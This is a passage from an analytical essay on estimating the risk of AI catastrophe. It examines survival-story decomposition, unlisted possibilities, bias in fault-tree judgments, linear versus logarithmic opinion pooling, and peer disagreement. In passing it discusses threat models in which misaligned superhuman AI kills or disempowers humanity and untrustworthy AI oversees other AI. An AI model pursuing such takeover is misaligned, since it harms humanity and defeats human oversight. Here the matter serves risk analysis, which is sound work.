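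Dung concludes that multiplying the probabilities of the four failures gives only an upper bound on the risk, because any survival story left out would lower the risk. The more traditional method, which Carlsmith used, estimates the risk from particular ways that AI could destroy humanity. This gives a lower bound, because there may be other ways. Dung recommends using both methods. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

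Pessimists often conclude that we are almost certainly going to die because they have found a fatal flaw in every hopeful story they have heard. But if Dung is right, this reasoning shows only that the risk is at most some figure close to 100 percent, which optimists can accept. To show that the risk is at least 95 percent, pessimists need a direct argument that AI will cause catastrophe, or a reason to think that their list of hopeful stories is nearly complete.

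Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, and they are willing to add many competing AI systems as a fifth story. In their simple model, such a world is safer. Suppose half of all superhuman AI systems would be aligned. If only one is ever built, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If many are built and they bargain, humanity survives with about half the resources. However, the systems might fight instead, it might still be easy for the misaligned ones to kill everyone, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe reduces their capability somewhat.

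They doubt that the missing stories add much. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to your party. You list the obvious reasons he might not come, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate how likely each one is. Something not on the list could still keep him away, but that would be odd.

The analogy works because people have been to many parties and know why guests don't turn up, but nobody has watched a civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman AI. And the more thoroughly someone rules out the listed reasons, the more the unlisted ones matter. If you know your friend is well, the babysitter has arrived and there is no other party, but he still doesn't come, the reason is probably one you never thought of.

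If the listed stories cover nine-tenths of the probability of survival, the pessimist in the table should raise their estimate of survival from 34 percent to about 38 percent. On the same assumption, someone who gives the listed stories only 1 percent should raise their estimate to 1.1 percent and remain nearly certain of doom. But that person has dismissed almost every known way to survive, so they have little reason to assume that the known ways cover nine-tenths of the probability.

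### Putting a number on the unknown

Cappelen and his co-authors themselves suggested the obvious repair, which is to add a fifth line for "any other way humanity survives". Dung objects that this completes the list only formally, because nobody can estimate the probability of a group of stories without some idea of what is in it.

Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) shows how unstable the estimate can be. If four stories each have an even chance of saving humanity, the risk is 6.25 percent. Adding a catch-all with an even chance cuts it to about 3.1 percent. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk falls to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes that no number or range for the catch-all is sensible, so the overall risk can be stated only given some assumption about the catch-all.

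The example is too generous to the unknown. Not knowing what the catch-all contains is no reason to assume that it holds four coin tosses, any of which could prevent catastrophe. But Grossi's conclusion would still be awkward for people at both extremes. A person who is 95 percent sure of catastrophe must believe that the catch-all adds very little to the chance of survival, and a person who puts the risk at 0.01 percent must believe that unknown disasters add very little to the risk. Neither can then claim that the unknown is impossible to estimate. Someone who won't choose a single number can still use a range. If their listed worldviews average a 99 percent risk of catastrophe, and the catch-all gets anywhere from 0 to 30 percent of the probability with an even chance of survival, their overall risk is between 84 and 99 percent.

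The list can also make survival look too likely. Grossi points out that people will probably need AI to oversee powerful AI. If alignment has failed, nobody can trust the AI doing the overseeing, so many oversight methods fail too. If half the probability of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, the chance that oversight works after alignment fails is 25 percent rather than 50, and the risk in the even-chances example is about 9.4 percent rather than 6.25. If a further share depends on a ban that has also failed, the risk is about 10.4 percent. The formula allows for this because it uses the chance that oversight works after the other stories have failed, but someone who enters 50 percent for every story has probably not considered it. The exact figures rely on dividing probability equally between kinds of oversight, which Grossi admits is a controversial way to handle ignorance.

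Pursuing one story can even damage another. In Grossi's example, an accident serves as a warning shot and governments cut AI research, but somebody eventually builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. The people who have to control it then have only outdated methods, and the cuts come to be regretted.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different doubt, about whether each story would be enough. She compares the risk to a financial crisis, in which banks slowly run down their reserves and nothing goes wrong until a shock brings down the weakened system. Society could become fragile in a similar way by depending on many moderately capable AI systems, so a technical plateau might not keep people safe.

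Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years is "extremely powerful" by their definition, so such a future contains no technical plateau. This reply has the same weakness as counting rival AI systems as oversight. A person who gave a technical plateau a 10 percent chance probably imagined that AI stalls and everyone is fine, without checking whether stalled AI could still make society collapse. If they overlooked that possibility, their estimate of the risk is too low. So the product is an upper bound only if the person has judged each listed story correctly.

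### How people judge what is not on the list

In 1978, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published experiments that measured what happens when a list leaves things out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated how often each caused the failure.

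Those who saw the whole tree gave "all other problems" 7.8 percent. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches, which the first group had given a total of 39 percent. The second group should therefore have given "all other problems" 46.8 percent, but gave it only 14. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, should have given it 61.1 percent but gave it 22.7. The two groups assigned between a sixth and just over a quarter of the missing probability to "all other problems", and most of the rest to the branches they could see.

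Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give a low probability to a fault tree's catch-all branch. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the list to include whatever matters. If trust is the reason, a low figure can be quite sensible when a mechanic drew the tree. It is less sensible for AI, because nobody has the kind of experience that makes a mechanic's list trustworthy.

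In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed a general theory to explain results like these, in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. People think an event is more likely when the description spells out the ways it could happen, and less likely when it spells out the ways the alternative could happen. In one study, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. When the researchers split the question into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73 percent.

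Splitting an event into its parts cannot change its probability, and adding details to a single story cannot make it more likely. A treaty that ends the danger is at least as likely as a treaty that ends the danger after a cyberattack on a hospital. But the second is easier to imagine, so it may feel more likely.

The detailed scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can make their case feel stronger through this effect, without adding evidence. The effect works for optimists too. If a pessimist insists that hopeful people describe exactly how humanity survives, and they respond with eight vivid stories, survival will seem more likely to everyone who hears them, so the demand may weaken the pessimist's position.

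These experiments suggest that people give too little probability to whatever is missing from a list. A list of survival stories would lead them to underrate unknown rescues, but a list of disasters would also lead them to underrate unknown disasters, so the experiments aren't a reason for hope in general. Nor can anyone correct their catch-all probability by multiplying it by six, because Fischhoff and his colleagues had a full tree to compare with the shortened ones, and there isn't one for AI.

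### Which way mistakes point

Whether unlisted futures are mostly good or bad depends on what happens when people turn out to be wrong about AI. Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* contrasts modern aviation, a case of default success, with new computer programs, a case of default failure. Default failure is typical of first attempts and of systems that a competent adversary is trying to break, and superhuman AI could involve both.

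Langosco imagines Alice, who thinks doom is very likely, and Bob, who tells her that she is overconfident because nobody can predict new technologies. If failure is the default, Bob's point doesn't support his case. A head of security who thinks her company's system is insecure shouldn't be reassured to hear that she doesn't fully understand it, because her ignorance makes a break-in more likely. So Bob should offer particular reasons for optimism, such as a realistic way to delay superhuman AI while researchers solve alignment.

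A confident forecast of disaster can also be right when most of the details are wrong. Langosco gives the example of people who said in February 2020 that COVID was about 90 percent likely to be a disaster. The virus was new and they got many specifics wrong, but those didn't matter much.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a podcast interview. He said he was certainly wrong about something, but that when people build a rocket for the first time, their mistakes don't usually make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. By analogy, he argued, unexpected facts about AI should mostly make alignment harder.

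The rocket analogy describes builders' mistakes well, but Yudkowsky is predicting whether other people can build the rocket, and such predictions are often too pessimistic. A forecaster might see that the heat of re-entry would destroy a spacecraft and never imagine the tiles that engineers later invent to protect it. So Yudkowsky could be right that builders' surprises tend to be bad and still be wrong about how hard the problem is. His best answer is that someone must invent the tiles, and engineers rarely solve a problem by accident. That is true, but many people are now trying to solve alignment on purpose.

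Optimists can misuse uncertainty as well. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander describes the fallacy as arguing that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore everything will be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that doom from AI is one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead with AI.

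Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could say what would happen, but few people would find that uncertainty reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, with killing us as only one of them, wouldn't justify putting the danger at 1 percent. Some items on the list are far more likely than others, and anyone could lower the figure by adding more items.

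Past cases don't settle it either. None of the roughly hundred major inventions since farming began has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander counters that about a dozen times a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species wiped out the old, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about what AI is like.

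Alexander says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. That is a reasonable first guess about a claim made of nonsense words, but when someone gives every possible outcome the same probability, the result depends on how they divide the outcomes. Splitting catastrophe into extinction and loss of control would raise its total probability from 50 to 67 percent. Neither figure is close to 95 percent, so nobody can become nearly certain of doom from ignorance alone.

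The moderates' best reply to Langosco is that people also disagree about whether failure is the default. A commenter on the post said he couldn't see why it would be without the standard picture, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random and unfriendly goal. He said optimists deny that picture. Langosco agreed that the claim of default failure needs supporting reasons, and said the post wasn't meant to give all of them.

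This matters a lot for the unlisted remainder, because by definition it contains futures in which the pessimistic worldview is wrong. A pessimist can't assume that the risk there is as high as it is on that worldview. Some reasons for expecting failure would still apply, such as that first attempts at difficult things usually go wrong. But most failed first attempts don't kill everyone. When early rockets blew up on the launch pad, engineers built more. To argue that failure would be catastrophic, a pessimist must add something like the claim that a failed superintelligence leaves nobody to try again, and that claim will also be false in some unlisted futures.

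Langosco's own sketch of a pessimist's reasoning allows for this. The pessimist puts the risk at 99 percent if their picture is right, and expects most surprises to make things worse. But some could help, such as better tools for understanding AI systems, regulation that provides ten more years, or more scientists taking the danger seriously. None is likely to be enough alone, but several together might be, so the pessimist ends up at about 90 percent. That is below near-certainty, even in a defence of confident predictions of doom, although Langosco says the size of the reduction is debatable.

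### A remainder of 10 percent

The next table shows how the overall risk changes when someone sets aside 10 percent of their probability for futures they haven't listed. The new figure is 0.9 times their earlier average plus 0.1 times the risk in those unlisted futures.

| Average over the listed worldviews | Overall if the remainder's risk is 50% | Overall if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
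| 97% | 92.3% | 96.8% |
| 89.9% | 85.9% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 54.5% |

The first column roughly represents having no idea what the default is, and the second roughly represents believing that the default is failure. In the top row, whether the person is nearly certain depends on which column applies. The third row uses the average from the original worked example. Adding a remainder with a 95 percent risk slightly raises the overall risk in that row, so admitting that a list is incomplete doesn't always make a person more hopeful.

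For the pessimist in the top row, the remainder's risk must be at least 59 percent to keep the overall risk at 95 percent. That is not an extreme claim, since someone who finds default failure and total ignorance equally plausible would average the two and put the remainder's risk at 72.5 percent, making the overall risk 96.4 percent. If the listed worldviews average 97 percent, the remainder's risk must be at least 77 percent, and the same 72.5 percent estimate gives an overall risk of 94.6 percent, just below 95.

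The 10 percent is only an illustration. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments is one way to think about its size, as long as nobody subtracts twice for the same doubt. The remainder also has to exclude anything already on the list. If by "something turning up" someone means that alignment proves easy, that hope belongs under easier alignment.

The remainder also lowers the limit on the weight a pessimist can give to hopes they can describe. Without a remainder, the limit for easier alignment was 4.8 percent. With a remainder of 10 percent at the compromise risk of 72.5 percent, and the other figures unchanged, the limit falls to 1.6 percent.

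## Linear and logarithmic pooling

Every overall estimate so far has been a weighted arithmetic average. Many forecasters instead take a geometric average of odds. In the original worked example, that would raise the probability of catastrophe from 89.9 percent to about 97.9 percent. A pessimist could then keep every hopeful worldview at its full weight and still be nearly certain of doom.

### The two formulas

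Linear pooling is the weighted average used so far. With p₁ to pₙ for the probabilities and w₁ to wₙ for their weights, it is:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Logarithmic pooling, which philosophers usually call geometric pooling, averages the logarithms of the odds. A person first converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), and then calculates the pooled odds O:

ln O = w₁ ln o₁ + w₂ ln o₂ + … + wₙ ln oₙ

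The pooled probability is O / (1 + O). In the worked example, the calculation looks like this:

| Worldview | Weight | Risk within it | Log odds | Weight × log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 85% | 99% | 4.60 | 3.91 |
| Gradual takeoff | 5% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Easier alignment | 5% | 15% | −1.73 | −0.09 |
| Useful warning shots | 5% | 40% | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| Total | 100% | | | 3.82 |

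A log-odds total of 3.82 corresponds to odds of about 46 to 1, or 97.9 percent. Gradual takeoff and useful warning shots cancel out because their estimates of 60 and 40 percent are equally far from 50. Easier alignment lowered the arithmetic average more than any other hopeful worldview, but in the logarithmic pool it offsets only about 2 percent of the pessimistic worldview's contribution.

The rules differ so much because log odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent. Going from 50 to 99 percent adds 4.6 to the log odds, and so does going from 99 to 99.99 percent. Small changes to an extreme probability therefore have a large effect on the logarithmic pool but hardly any on the linear pool. In the next table, only the risk within the pessimistic worldview changes.

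| Risk within the pessimistic worldview | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| 99% | 89.9% | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| 100% | 90.8% | 100% |

Linear pooling cannot give a probability of doom above 90.75 percent here, because the three optimistic worldviews contribute 9.25 percentage points to the probability of survival even if doom is certain under the pessimistic one.

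Logarithmic pooling pulls the result towards the more extreme probability, so it can also give a much lower estimate of doom than linear pooling. With equal weights on 99.9 and 20 percent, linear pooling gives 60 percent and logarithmic pooling gives 94 percent. With equal weights on 95 and 0.1 percent, linear pooling gives 48 percent and logarithmic pooling gives only 12 percent.

### Zeros, shared evidence and grouping

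If one probability with a positive weight is exactly zero, logarithmic pooling gives zero, whatever the others are. Likewise, a probability of exactly 100 percent forces the result to 100 percent. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, note that people usually regard this veto as a major defect, but they describe a situation in which it is useful: everyone starts with the same probabilities, privately learns something true, and then announces their new probabilities. If someone announces a zero, the others can infer that this person has ruled a possibility out.

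*Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives an example with two coin tosses. You see the first toss land heads, and a friend sees the second land tails. If you pool your probabilities for the four possible sequences logarithmically, heads followed by tails gets 100 percent, which is correct. Linear pooling gives that sequence a third and leaves the other two-thirds on sequences that one of you knows did not happen.

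Forecasters who put the risk of AI doom at zero or 100 percent have not observed the outcome, and they may only have rounded their estimates. It makes little sense for one such estimate to determine the pooled result whatever the other forecasters believe, as can happen under logarithmic pooling.

Logarithmic pooling has an advantage over linear pooling when everyone learns the same thing and agrees on how strong the evidence is, because it gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose two people with equal weights put the chance of doom at 80 and 20 percent. They then see evidence that both consider four times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. If they pool logarithmically first, they get 50 percent, which the evidence raises to 80. If they each update first, they reach 94.1 and 50 percent, which also pool to 80. Linear pooling leads to 80 percent if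 they pool first, but 72 if they update first.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), call this property external Bayesianity, and they doubt that linear pooling is much worse for lacking it. In their example, Daniel and Fang seem equally expert about horse racing. Daniel thinks that a horse called Sugar very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very likely didn't. A newspaper then reports that she won. Daniel's prediction was better, so it is natural to give his opinion about today's race more weight than before.

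A theorem by Howard Raiffa, which Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, gives the correct way to change the weights. Each new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the person gave to the evidence. Suppose the evidence about doom had an 80 percent chance of appearing if doom was coming and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The person at 80 percent gave the evidence a 68 percent chance, and the person at 20 percent gave it a 32 percent chance, so equal weights become 68 and 32 percent. The linear pool of their updated probabilities, 94.1 and 50 percent, is then 80 percent, and the order of pooling and updating no longer matters. Someone who updates their weights on worldviews in response to evidence already follows this rule, so they can average over the worldviews linearly without any correction.

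Another complaint about linear pooling, listed in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), is that two events can become related in the average even if everyone thinks they are independent. This is an advantage when averaging worldviews. In the earlier Trump example, the average correctly linked the six stages, because each win was evidence that he was an exceptionally good campaigner.

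The result of logarithmic pooling also depends on how people group the outcomes. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Rodrigo and Stefan both think the chance of no rain is 50 percent, but they disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. If they pool over "rain" and "no rain", the chance of no rain stays at 50 percent. If they pool over "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", it rises to about 51.5 percent.

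The distortion can be larger for catastrophe. Suppose one person gives extinction 90 percent and permanent loss of control 6 percent, while another gives extinction 6 percent and loss of control 90 percent. Both are 96 percent sure of catastrophe. Logarithmic pooling over extinction, loss of control and survival gives catastrophe a probability of 92 percent, so the pooled estimate falls short of near-certainty even though both people are nearly certain of doom. Linear pooling gives 96 percent however each person divides that probability between extinction and loss of control.

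Elkin and Pettigrew also report a theorem that if a group's pooled probabilities are not a weighted average of its members' probabilities, there is some other set of probabilities that every member expects to be more accurate. The theorem applies to the pair who are 96 percent sure of catastrophe, because their pooled probability of 92 percent is not a weighted average of their opinions.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

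In 2022, a philanthropic fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk from AI. One entry, "Dissolving AI Risk" by a writer using the name Froolow, put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. Froolow surveyed people interested in the subject about the stages of Carlsmith's argument and combined their answers into many synthetic forecasts. The 1.6 percent was the geometric mean of the odds in those forecasts, while the arithmetic mean of the forecasts was about 9.7 percent.

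Froolow's own results show that 1.6 percent cannot be the overall risk. The essay gave a 7.6 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. As one commenter pointed out, those worlds alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk (0.076 × 0.35), even if every other world is safe.

Another commenter offered a counterexample with two coin flips. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin has a 99 percent chance of landing heads, and if it lands tails, the second coin has a 1 percent chance. The overall chance that the second flip lands heads is 50 percent, but the geometric mean of 99 and 1 percent is 9.9 percent. The chance of tails would also come out at 9.9 percent, so the two would not add up to 100 percent.

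This example refutes the geometric mean of probabilities, which Froolow had not used. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50 percent, because 1 and 99 percent are equally far from 50. The commenter also had a better example. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1 or 49 percent, with equal probability. The overall chance is 25 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it is worth $5 on average, but someone who put the chance at 9 percent would turn it down.

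Froolow defended the geometric mean of odds only weakly, and said that the essay's main point was about the spread of possible risks. In his analogy, a homeowner believes their house has a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year, then learns that the risk is 50 percent if an electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1 percent if he didn't. Finding out who did the wiring is now worthwhile, because the owner should act very differently in the two cases.

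That is good advice, but it doesn't change the price of insurance. For the average to be 10 percent, there must be about an 18 percent chance that Smith did the wiring. With those weights, the geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of about 2.3 percent. If 10 percent of such houses burned down each year, a company that based its premiums on 2.3 percent would soon go bankrupt.

### The case for averaging odds

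The researcher Jaime Sevilla made the best-known case for logarithmic pooling in an online debate among forecasters. He argued that arithmetic averages discard information from people with good reason to be extreme. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10 percent chance and a well-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic average is about 5 percent, and would barely change if the insider had said 1 in 10,000. Logarithmic pooling gives 1.04 percent in the first case and 0.33 percent in the second.

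He also relied on forecasting records. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and it did better still when they "extremized" it, pushing the result further from 50 percent. A commenter then tested the rules on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better.

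| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best in both columns, but switching to it helped less than giving recent forecasts more weight did. Extremizing did not reliably help on these questions.

Recent work with AI forecasters is less favourable to log-odds averaging. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a paper on combining repeated forecasts from an AI system, found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. It attributes part of the benefit of log odds to failed runs. One failed run in five lowers a forecast of 95 percent by about nine points under arithmetic averaging and by about four under log-odds averaging. *Two Heads Are Better Than One*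 (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker systems matched or beat the strongest system when pooled linearly with weights learned from past forecasts.

So logarithmic pooling has a modest advantage on many ordinary questions, particularly when the forecasters are people. Researchers could score those forecasts against the answers, but nobody can do that for doom, and those scores don't show which rule is right when the probabilities come from worldviews.

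### Objections to averaging odds

Toby Ord, who had earlier written with Hillerbrand and Sandberg about flawed scientific arguments, objected that Sevilla's rule can lead to terrible decisions. In one example, two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday rental will collapse tonight. One says 50 percent and the other says about one in ten trillion. Logarithmic pooling makes the house look safe, even though sleeping there would be a terrible decision.

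Another commenter replied that competent, calibrated forecasters would almost never disagree that much. Ord answered that scientists often do give such numbers, because they don't allow for mistakes in their calculations. The smaller probability might therefore reflect overconfidence instead of better information.

He also described a case in which every kind of average gives the wrong answer. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50 percent chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win. No rule that uses only the two numbers could get this right, because the answer depends on what each player knew.

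Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises a problem similar to the one with rain. Exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Averaging the log odds separately for each event gives each event 32.5 percent, so the total is 97.5 percent rather than 100. A commenter suggested scaling the probabilities up to a third each. Mennen objected that the probability given to one event would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the others.

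The replies to Mennen also show that arithmetic averages can fail badly. Suppose nine people say that a random lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 percent, which would make lottery tickets look like a good investment. But another commenter imagined the same ten numbers for the chance of catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that every known variant of the COVID virus contains it, so in this case the tenth person deserves nearly all the weight.

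Mennen claimed that averaging log odds is never correct, which seems too strong. One commenter simulated experts who watch the same process unfold but stop watching at different times. The experts who watch longest tend to have the most extreme and most accurate probabilities. In these simulations, averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities.

### Exclusive worldviews and separate evidence

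Most of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the probabilities describe. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) starts with an ambiguous question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, and the probability of a yes answer is 30 percent for one and 80 percent for the other, the overall probability is 55 percent. Only one meaning applies, so the law of total probability requires an arithmetic average.

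Exactly one worldview is right, as with the two meanings of "Cambridge". Sevilla accepted this exception in his debate with Ord, agreeing that the arithmetic average is entirely justified for predictions that start from exclusive and exhaustive assumptions, and he repeats the point in his later advice. He recommends logarithmic pooling for people who have each already considered every possibility they know of.

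Using the wrong rule can be expensive when the probabilities are extreme. Tammet and colleagues measure the loss in bits per bet, where losing one bit means ending up with half as much money as a gambler who knows the correct probability. In their simulation of alternative cases, the loss from logarithmic pooling was only 0.002 bits per bet. In the worked example it would be about 0.12, assuming the weights and risks are correct. After about nine such bets, a gambler who used 97.9 percent would typically have half as much money as one who used 89.9 percent.

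Tammet and colleagues show that when two people start from the same probability and have independent evidence, the correct way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the strength of their evidence. Suppose two researchers who both started at 10 percent now put the chance of doom at 30 percent. Each has found evidence that favours doom by almost 4 to 1, and together their evidence should raise the probability to about 62 percent. If they both started at 50 percent instead, each has found evidence against doom, and the combined probability should be about 16 percent. Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 30 percent in either case, because neither accounts for the starting probability.

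Logarithmic pooling is therefore a compromise even when people have separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who toss the same biased coin. One gets 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other gets 30 heads in a different 100. Logarithmically pooling their probabilities for each possible bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. But together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, which should make them more confident that the chance of heads is close to 50%.

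In the same example, when both people have made equally many tosses, pooling over the possible biases in this way often gives, surprisingly, the arithmetic average of their predictions for the next toss rather than the logarithmic pool. If one person saw 98 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 20 in 100, their combined data suggest about a 59 percent chance of heads on the next toss. The arithmetic average of 98 and 20 percent is also 59 percent, but their logarithmic pool is about 78 percent.

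Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, are more critical of linear pooling of people's opinions. They think it can be a fair procedure but has no justification as a way to find the truth. They prefer geometric pooling when people share the same information, and multiplying probabilities when the information is private. Elkin and Pettigrew's accuracy theorem gives linear pooling more support, but the dispute is about groups of people. It doesn't affect the rule for one person who considers several mutually exclusive worldviews.

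### Whether a pessimist can change the rule

The person in the worked example cannot reach a 97.9 percent chance of doom by switching to logarithmic pooling. That rule leaves only 2.1 percent for survival, but easier alignment alone contributes 4.25 percentage points. Similarly, "Dissolving AI Risk" left less probability for doom than its most dangerous worlds contributed on their own.

Switching to logarithmic pooling has the same effect as cutting the weights on the hopeful worldviews without saying so. A linear average of the same risks would reach 97.9 percent only if the three hopeful worldviews had a total weight of about 1.9 percent instead of 15. A pessimist may have good reasons for a weight that low, but those reasons have to be about AI, not the choice of formula.

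The table shows how much switching between linear and logarithmic pooling could change the limits that near-certainty of doom puts on a single hopeful worldview. It assumes a 20 percent risk within that worldview.

| Risk within the pessimistic worldview | Largest hopeful weight, linear | Largest hopeful weight, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% | 27.6% |
| 99.9% | 6.1% | 47.8% |

In the bottom row, someone could give almost half their belief to a worldview on which humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival and still report a 95 percent chance of doom. But giving that much belief to that worldview alone makes survival at least 38 percent likely.

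A pessimist might answer that the four rows are four advisers, and that the weights measure how much to trust each one. Logarithmic pooling would then be defensible, but the pessimist would need to collect new numbers from the advisers. The 99 percent figure is the risk if the pessimistic worldview is right, while an adviser's overall estimate should also allow for the chance that the worldview is wrong.

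Those numbers could easily be worse for the pessimist, because optimists can be extreme too. If two advisers say 99 percent and a third shares LeCun's 0.01 percent, linear pooling with equal weights gives 66 percent and logarithmic pooling gives just under 50 percent. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI, the two groups' final median estimates were 0.12 and 20 percent. Pooling those medians with equal weights gives about 10 percent linearly and 1.7 percent logarithmically. A pessimist who prefers logarithmic pooling for people's forecasts has to use it here too, although whether anyone should defer to such a group at all is a separate question.

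Logarithmic pooling still has a legitimate use inside a single worldview. Suppose two advisers with different evidence estimate the risk at 95 and 99.9 percent if the pessimistic worldview is right. Linear pooling gives 97.5 percent and logarithmic pooling gives 99.3 percent. Using those figures in the worked example, and then averaging linearly over the worldviews, gives overall risks of 88.6 and 90.1 percent. The two results differ by about 1.5 percentage points, and both are well short of near-certainty.

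## Whether other researchers' disagreement should lower the estimate

Suppose a pessimist has weighed every hopeful worldview and still puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. Many people who have studied the same arguments put it at 10 or 20 percent. Somebody has misjudged the arguments, and the pessimist has to decide how likely it is to be the others.

### What a peer's disagreement shows

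Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence about it and are equally good at assessing that evidence. In a well-known 2007 example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. At least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has a reason to think it was the other. Christensen concludes that each should lose confidence and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

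Adam Elga turned this idea into a general rule, the equal weight view. Under this rule, you estimate how likely you are to be the one who is right if you and another person disagree, before you learn what they think. If you do disagree, you use that estimate as your probability of being right, which is 50 percent when the other person is a peer. You can't lower your estimate of their reliability just because you think they got this question wrong.

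Thomas Kelly thinks the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence supports a 90 percent chance of something, and one person says 90 percent while a peer says 20. Under the equal weight view, both should move the same distance, although only one of them misread the evidence. Kelly thinks the person who read it correctly can be justified in moving less. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is also evidence, and that agreement among enough independent peers can outweigh a person's own reading.

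If Kelly is right, a pessimist with good arguments need not lower their estimate much. But people with bad arguments usually think their arguments are good, so his view gives little help to a pessimist trying to tell which kind they have.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under strict conditions, two people cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. They must start from the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, which means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

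Researchers who disagree need not settle on an estimate between their own. In Ord's card game, the players with the jack and the queen each start by giving the third player a 50 percent chance of winning. Once they heard each other's estimates, each could tell that the other doesn't have the king, so both would raise their estimate to 100 percent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption that people start with identical probabilities is doubtful in practice, and that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. The theorem still implies that if two people have told each other their estimates of doom and continue to disagree, at least one of its conditions has failed. A pessimist who doesn't lower their estimate is assuming that the others are mostly responsible for that failure.

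### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the habit of distrusting your own reasoning whenever experts or peers disagree with it. He thinks people should look at why a group would be right. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it, but many institutions have no such mechanism.

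His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was badly harming the economy by creating too little money. Its policymakers didn't profit from getting the policy right, and outsiders couldn't profit from correcting it. The bank later changed course, and he says the economy improved. He also gives a smaller example, in which he filled his home with more than a hundred bright bulbs to treat his partner's winter depression after the standard light box had failed. This seemed to work, although he could find no study that had tried it.

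Yudkowsky also rejects the argument that nobody should trust their own reasoning because a crank could claim to trust his own too. A crank can misuse almost any rule, including good ones. Yudkowsky recommends making many predictions and bets, and using the results to learn when you can trust yourself.

He is right that a consensus deserves only as much trust as the process that produced it. But his two examples are successes he could check afterwards, and they don't show how often people who overrule experts turn out to be wrong. On Japan, he also sided with some economists against others, which is easier than overruling nearly everyone. Someone who is 99 percent sure of doom has to overrule most machine learning researchers and most people who work on alignment. The book's advice to build a record of predictions is hard to follow here, because nobody will be able to score a prediction of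 doom in time.

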